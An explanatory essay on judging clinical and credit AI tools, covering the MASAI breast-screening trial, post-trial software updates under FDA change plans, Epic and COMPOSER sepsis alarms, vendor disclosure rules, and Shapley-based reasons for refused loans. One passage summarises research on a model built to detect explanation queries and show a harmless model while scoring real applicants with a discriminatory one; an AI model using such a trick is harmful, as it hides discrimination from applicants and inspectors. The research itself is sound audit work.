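European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites took part. A computer assigned each woman's images at random to standard double reading or to the following procedure:

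1. The software, Transpara 1.7, gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist first reads the images unaided and then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and can take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

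The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

Radiologists made every recall decision. They were supposed to recall women to whom the software gave the very highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have increased total recalls in the AI group by more than a third. The software alone decided whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, and about 92% of the women in the AI group had only one reader.

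This difference affects what a trial must measure. IDx-DR gives the same answer whoever operates it, so researchers could compare its output with the true diagnosis. With Transpara, the outcome depends on how radiologists respond to the scores and marks, so researchers had to compare two complete screening procedures. Responsibility also differs, because the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for its results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

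The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The numbers of interval cancers given here are calculated from the published rates.

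| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% refers to readings, and the saving in hours may be smaller because a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look at a case may take longer over it.

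The increase in detection may not carry over to other ways of using AI. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist paired with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Those studies also used different software, so it is impossible to tell whether the software or the procedure accounts for the gap. MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and nearly all its radiologists had more than five years' experience. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI would not save a second reading there.

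### Cancers between screenings

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common when most women had only one reader. The researchers decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which is called a non-inferiority test. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. A 2026 expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant but the trial as a milestone.

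The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 with double reading. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

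Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that radiologists in the other group would find at the next screening, and finding these earlier could save lives. Others may grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity.

The types of tumour give some evidence on whether earlier detection explains the difference. The AI group had no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue). It also had more small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, including some of the more dangerous subtypes. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under a microscope. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings, especially fewer advanced ones, would be good evidence that earlier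 detection accounts for most of the difference. The trial has not shown any effect on deaths.

### Changing the software after the trial

Medical software, unlike a drug, may change after its trial. When MASAI's final results appeared in January 2026, a newer version of Transpara had been available for more than a year.

The FDA at first required a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* placed the product in a new category, retinal diagnostic software. Makers of software in this category must write a protocol stating how large a technical change would have to be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

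In December 2022, Congress added *§ 360e–4* to the U.S. Code, which lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with its product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without applying again. The product must already be safe and effective without those changes. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes for devices.

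The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A maker might plan to retrain a model on more images, accept images from another camera, or improve performance for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The intended use must stay the same. In an FDA example, a maker retrains software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The new version is 20% faster and just as accurate, as the plan requires, so the maker can release it. The maker would have to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not mention that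 change.

The protection a plan gives depends on its tests. Suppose a plan for retinal software requires at least 85% sensitivity on stored images from 198 patients with the disease, the same number as in the IDx-DR trial. A new version would have to detect the disease in at least 169 of them. If its true sensitivity were only 82%, it would still pass about one time in eight. A stricter plan could use more patients or require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above some limit. The FDA also wants makers to keep test images separate from training images, because a model tested on images it was trained on would seem more accurate than it is.

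Small losses could also add up over several updates. The law partly guards against this. When a company seeks clearance for a new product because it is equivalent to an existing one, the FDA must compare the new product with the version of the existing one that the agency originally reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan.

### What remains of the trial evidence

Whether a trial's results apply to a new version of a system depends on what has changed. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a database entry that reproduces the FDA's 2021 clearance of an updated IDx-DR, lists no new clinical data. The changes mostly affected the operator's screens and the transfer of images, and the maker relied on software tests, a usability study and the 2018 trial. That seems reasonable for changes that do not affect the diagnosis.

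A later product, LumineticsGo, uses a handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with lower contrast and less of the retina in view. Because these images contain less information, the earlier accuracy figures might not apply to them. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of the product that the maker ran at eight primary care practices in 2023.

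Retraining or redesigning the diagnostic model is harder to judge. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7 with its successor, 2.1, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations from 2009 to 2018. The new version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642 with the old version. Of the 200 interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the new version gave the top score to 89 and the old version to 90.

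Individual scores moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score and 11 fell from it. Under the MASAI procedure, the mammograms of those 11 would no longer have had a second reader. Of the 3,071 women who had had false alarms, the new version gave 963 the top score, up from 774. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the higher scores and were surprised that some cancers scored lower.

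They suggest that version 2.1 might find even more cancers than were found in MASAI. That is possible, but the new version improved only on cancers that radiologists had already found without AI. It was no better overall on interval cancers, which are a more useful guide to what the software might add.

Rerunning stored images works much better for software that decides alone than for software that radiologists use to help them decide. Researchers could run a new version of IDx-DR on the photographs from the 2018 trial and calculate its sensitivity against the original reference grades. The main step they could not repeat is the one where the software rejects a poor image and the operator takes another. Rerunning the MASAI images would produce new scores, but nobody knows how the radiologists would have responded to them. A maker could therefore meet every accuracy target in its plan without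 showing that the new version works as well in a screening programme as the old one.

### Accepting results without an explanation

Outsiders cannot inspect the code of IDx-DR or Transpara, and neither trial depended on explaining individual results. The trials tested whether the systems worked under particular conditions. The IDx-DR trial estimated the system's accuracy for adults without a previous diagnosis, photographed with one model of camera. The Transpara trial compared two ways of running a Swedish screening programme.

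The best argument for accepting trial evidence is that it measures what patients most need to know. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. Being able to explain a decision also does not make it accurate. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina by eye found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same severity standard. Those studies had different patients, so they do not prove that IDx-DR is better than a specialist, but they make it hard to justify insisting on a human examination merely because the examiner can give reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds that the evidence that AI helps clinicians with images and procedures is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, because both have had randomised trials. The argument does not extend to software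 without such evidence, including hospital prediction tools adopted before any trial.

The main argument against relying on trials alone is that a trial gives averages for the people who took part, and an explanation can help predict what will happen to others. Only 12 of the 819 participants in the IDx-DR analysis were Asian. The researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but 12 people were too few to reveal one. They therefore also cite the system's design as a reason to expect less risk of racial bias. IDx-DR uses separate detectors for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another model combines their outputs. These signs of disease are the same in every ethnic group. This is a sensible reason for confidence, but it does not replace testing, because a detector may still be worse at picking up the same sign in some eyes.

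Knowing how the system works also helped the researchers explain its errors. Specificity was higher in patients over 65. The researchers think this is probably because younger people often have a more reflective layer on the retina, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. A developer who knows this can collect more images of young eyes and test whether the false alarms decrease. Larsen and colleagues had no comparable explanation for the cancers whose scores fell, which makes it harder to predict what the next version of Transpara will miss.

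For screening, the trial evidence seems sufficient to justify using these systems without a full explanation of how they work, as long as the patients, equipment and software closely match those in the trial. A specialist examines everyone with a positive result, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. The case is weaker when a clinic changes the camera or a maker changes the model, because nobody can tell from the model itself whether the trial results still apply.

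## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, so many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk score throughout the stay, often every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Experts often disagree about which patients had sepsis and when it began. This makes the software's errors harder to count than those of diabetic retina screening, where experts can usually agree afterwards whether a retina showed disease.

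### Why an early warning is hard to score

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to hospital records. The choice of rule changes both the number of cases and the apparent quality of the software. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model made by Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use. They ran it on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals and scored it against three established definitions:

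| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 2, 5 and 6. These make six pairs, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC does not show how many alarms are false, because that also depends on the alarm threshold and on how common sepsis is.

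A model's AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. In Dutta and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of emergency department visits ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

A model may also learn from treatment that has already begun. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal definition at 2 p.m. A model that takes antibiotics as an input could raise an alarm at 12:30 and be credited with a 90-minute warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The labels also depend on what staff did. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require staff to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone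 missed does not count as a case.

### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. Models of this kind are interpretable, but Epic's was proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that its opacity concerned outside researchers, although Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

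*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These percentages imply that it caught about 840 cases, missed about 1,700 and raised false alarms in about 6,200 other stays.

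Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A hospital buying an alarm wants to know whether it will detect cases that doctors have missed, but Epic's figures measured how well the model predicted what doctors would do.

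A later study by Kamran and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues cite, tested this more directly. The first model's AUC was 0.62 overall, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, or with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once. This distribution shift affects the patients most likely to need the alarm.

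### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. These changes address two of the main criticisms, but the calculation is harder to follow than the first version's weighted sum. The inputs still include medicines that staff have given.

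Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new one had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. To compare sites, the researchers found the score at which the new model caught 60% of cases at each:

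| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a larger share of its alarms were false than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

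The last row of the table reflects a limit on when the model works. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition in that hour without a blood count, and the researchers left them out. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. Staff had probably already recognised many of the excluded patients, since the definition requires a culture and antibiotics, but these patients don't count as cases the alarm caught.

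In these figures, an alarm is correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay, but a nurse deciding what to do now needs a stricter measure. When the researchers evaluated each score separately, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 scores above the threshold to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alarms but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

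The new model seems to depend less on treatment already begun. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop under Sepsis-3 for scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions.

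A live alarm can also look correct because of how doctors respond to it. It may prompt a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, and those actions count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues' study provides stronger evidence because no clinician saw the model's scores.

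The improvement has not reached every hospital. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### A model that can decline to answer

Developers can deal with distribution shift by adjusting a model to each hospital, or by having it detect unfamiliar patients and give them no score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system from the University of California San Diego that does the latter.

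Every hour, COMPOSER receives a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. It gives older measurements less weight, and a neural network condenses the data into a shorter list of numbers. The system compares this list with two stored sets of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. If the patient resembles neither set closely enough, COMPOSER marks the hour "indeterminate". Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

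The comparison uses conformal prediction, a method for setting a cut-off with a known error rate. Suppose a hospital wants to recognise patients who resemble its past sepsis cases, and accepts wrongly turning away a share α of them, here 5%:

1. It sets aside n = 99 past sepsis patients whom the developers did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. It gives each one a strangeness score, which is higher the less the patient resembles the training cases.
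3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.95, or the 95th. Say this score is 7.2.
4. It treats a new patient as familiar if her score is 7.2 or less.

If the new patient also has sepsis and comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the cut-off only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of wrongly turning her away is 5%. In general, a new case falls within the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α, which is called the coverage guarantee.

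Unlike Levy and Perl's certificate, the proof does not assume a bell curve, and it works for any model and any strangeness score. With a useless score, the test would still accept 95% of familiar patients, but it would also accept most unfamiliar ones. The same method can produce a set of possible answers. The hospital tests "sepsis" against calibration cases with sepsis and "no sepsis" against cases without it, then keeps every answer that passes.

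The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. This stops being true if the hospital opens a cancer ward or changes how often it orders blood tests. The guarantee fails under such distribution shifts, but a rise in the number of rejected patients can reveal them. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest updating the model when rejections rise.

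Even when cases are exchangeable, coverage holds only on average, not for each patient or subgroup. If one in ten sepsis patients is having chemotherapy, the test could accept only 59% of them and 99% of the rest, and overall coverage would still be 95%. Coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the cut-off from any one set will usually accept between 90% and 98% of future sepsis patients.

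COMPOSER does not meet the conditions for the guarantee. Its developers searched the training data for the two collections that gave the best results, rather than drawing them at random. They based the search on how much information was missing and how wrong the model's predictions were, with more weight on avoiding missed cases than false alarms. New patients are not exchangeable with collections chosen this way. The rejection rates support this. The cut-off was 5%, but COMPOSER rejected 7% to 14% of the hours that preceded sepsis and 14% to 28% of the others. The test may still be a useful filter, but only measured results can show whether it is.

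In intensive care at a second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of about six an hour. Yet the share of positive predictions that were correct was almost the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. This is hard to reconcile with so large a drop in false alarms unless the two measures count alarms differently. In a typical group of patients, COMPOSER's filter rejected the data from every hour before sepsis for only about 1% of those who developed it.

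When the system labels a patient indeterminate, staff must still decide what to do. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest that some indeterminate results could prompt staff to order the missing laboratory tests.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

The sepsis prediction model COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

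In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5% of sepsis patients, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The researchers' main result compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast of the death rate without COMPOSER, which was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). On that basis, the system reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points and saved 22 lives. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise in deaths that did not occur. Some rise was plausible, because the five months were mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. The forecast accounted for the season, patients' age and illnesses, COVID-19 infections and how busy the departments were.

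The comparison has other weaknesses:

- Both departments used the system, so there was no group without it over the same months. The researchers knew of no other improvement project at the time, but they could not rule out every other change.
- The launch came with training and feedback for nurses, which might have improved care even if the alerts had been useless.
- The alerts may have led doctors to test and treat milder cases, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients without saving anyone. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. However, the two groups were similarly ill at the start, which is evidence against this explanation.
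- Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose from 48% to 53%, which is a plausible way for the alerts to have helped. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. It is weak evidence that COMPOSER itself saved lives, but a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Boussina and colleagues also recommend. They cite a small, single-centre randomised study of Epic's alert, in which patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. Neither of the 2026 studies of Epic's new model measured its effect on patients' outcomes.

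### What vendors must disclose

Hospitals can judge such claims better if they know how a vendor built and tested its model. The US health department's technology office, ONC, certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. A rule finalised in December 2023 requires vendors of certified software to disclose information about the prediction tools they supply with it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes these "model card" requirements, which cover a tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation. Healthcare Dive reported that the information goes to a limited set of users, not to the public.

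This duty is due to end on December 28, 2026, when a rule that ONC published on October 28 takes effect. The rule removes all the disclosure requirements for decision support tools and the duty to manage the risks of predictive ones, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

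ONC has a point, because disclosure cannot replace local testing. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for its new model, close to what outsiders later found, but hospitals could not have worked out from that figure that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. The case for disclosure is stronger for the first model, because a buyer who knew that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and clinicians' actions could have questioned the reported accuracy before installing the model.

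Vendors may still have duties under nondiscrimination law, customer contracts and, for some tools, FDA rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Epic already gives its customers details of how it developed the new model. From December 28, a hospital that wants such details from another vendor may have to negotiate for them, and a small hospital will usually have less bargaining power and fewer staff to check them.

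## Reasons for automated credit decisions

A person refused a loan in the United States has a legal right to the reasons under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must send an adverse action notice that either states the "principal reasons" for the refusal or tells the applicant how to get them. For decades, lenders could take these reasons from a simple table of points. With newer models, they need a separate program to work out the reasons, and two sound programs can give different reasons for the same refusal.

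### From points to reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each item in his credit record and adds them up. To set the points, analysts look at past borrowers. Suppose 30% of those who defaulted had used more than 80% of their credit limits, compared with 10% of those who repaid. The "weight of evidence" for that category is the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. A regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient that accounts for the other items (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). If the coefficient is 0.8, and the lender's scale uses 20 points for each doubling of the odds of repayment, an applicant in this category gets 0.8 × 1.10 × 20/ln 2, or about 25, points fewer than he would in a category equally common in both groups.

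In this invented example, an applicant needs 200 points and has 170:

| Item | Applicant's record | His points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | One, eight months ago | 45 | 49 | 75 |
| Credit limits in use | 85% | 30 | 52 | 55 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 35 | 47 | 50 |
| Recent applications for credit | None | 60 | 54 | 55 |
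| Total | | 170 | 202 | 235 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for the notice rules, accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows the lender to name the items on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use the average of all applicants. Compared with people who barely passed, this applicant lost 22 points on his use of credit limits, 12 on the age of his oldest account and 4 on late payments. Compared with all applicants, he lost 30 on late payments, 25 on credit limits and 15 on account age. A lender that states two reasons would therefore name credit limits and account age under the first method, and late payments and credit limits under the second.

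Both notices would be accurate, and anyone with the scorecard could check them. Even when a person can follow the model completely, which reasons are the principal ones still depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

The interpretation also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

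### Dividing up a complex score

Some lenders now use models made of many small decision trees, like Epic's revised sepsis model. In such a model, the effect of one item can depend on the others. Heavy card use might add little risk for someone with a long, clean record but a lot for someone who has just missed a payment. The lender therefore can't look up a fixed number of points for heavy card use and needs a post-hoc explanation.

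The most common kind uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The best-known software for calculating them is called SHAP. One version, baseline Shapley, works like this:

1. Choose a reference, such as an applicant whom the lender approved.
2. Start with the reference's data and switch the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. Record how much each switch changes the score.
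3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching.
4. Average the changes for each input.

In symbols, the Shapley value of input j among n inputs is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with j added) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the reference values.

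*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four inputs. The model measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. Past delinquency adds 3 to the score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. A short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 together, but nothing separately. The inputs can be switched from the reference's values to the applicant's in 24 possible orders. In half of them, credit history switches before heavy use, so credit history adds 0 and heavy use adds 4. In the other half, these amounts are reversed, so each input averages 2. The four values, 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, add up to 9.5, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's.

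Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed this method for adverse action notices. They group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, and the factors with the largest values become the stated reasons.

As with the scorecard, the result depends on the reference. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much, using simulated credit records for which they knew the true risk formula. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. Choosing those 50 for their similarity to the refused applicant, instead of at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, which removed the model's errors, changed it for only about 7%.

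One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her card limits. The randomly chosen comparison group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any delinquency. Compared with that group, her delinquency explained more than the whole gap and her card use explained none of it. Everyone in the more similar group had also been delinquent, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. Each reason is correct for its own comparison, and the mathematics of Shapley values cannot determine which comparison the lender should make.

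### How explanations can fail

Shapley values are one of many explanation methods, and these methods often give different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Of the data scientists they interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Lenders would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

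Tests of which explanation is right can also disagree. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes a test of sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone triggers the penalty, but fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the default still triggers the penalty when the bankruptcy is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third based on small changes to the inputs, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

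Another problem arises when inputs carry much of the same information, as income and the debt-to-income ratio do. Training can produce two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it always puts one input above the other. The core of their proof, which they checked in Lean, is that a faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Only a ranking that allows ties can avoid this contradiction.

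Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, the ranking of inputs changed when the model was retrained with a different random starting point. An applicant's main reason may be more stable than this figure suggests. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept fairly stable ranks while the others shifted. Instability also does not make a notice false, because the law requires the lender to explain why its own model refused the applicant. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the explanations of at least 25 models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. However, a lender that scored applicants with only one of those models would then be giving reasons that came partly from models it had not used.

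A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to fool the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) shows how. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, query the model on artificial records that mix values from different people, and these records often look unlike real applicants. A program can detect them and score them with a harmless model, while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one. The explanation then describes the harmless model. An inspector with access to the whole program could find the switch, but not an applicant who sees only the notice.

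### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

The results above concern which input comes first. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution, the number a method assigns to an input, shows how the score would change if that input changed.

If a model uses only income, and an applicant who earns $40,000 scores 10 points less than a reference applicant who earns $60,000, the Shapley value of income is −10. In one such model, a small pay rise would lift the applicant's score. In another, the score dips between $40,000 and $45,000 before it climbs, so the same pay rise would lower it. The Shapley value is −10 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small pay rise would help.

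The theorem generalises this to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each gets the value it would have had on its own. For any behaviour someone wants to detect near the applicant's data, some models with it and some without it receive identical attributions. A test based on the attribution alone therefore cannot guarantee better results than guessing across all the models in the class.

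The theorem has three conditions:

- The input must take more than a few values.
- The reference data must include values outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks are.

Linear models do not meet the last condition, and their attributions do show the direction of each effect. A lender can also require that the score never fall as income rises. The theorem then no longer applies, but the lender already knows the direction of income's effect without an explanation.

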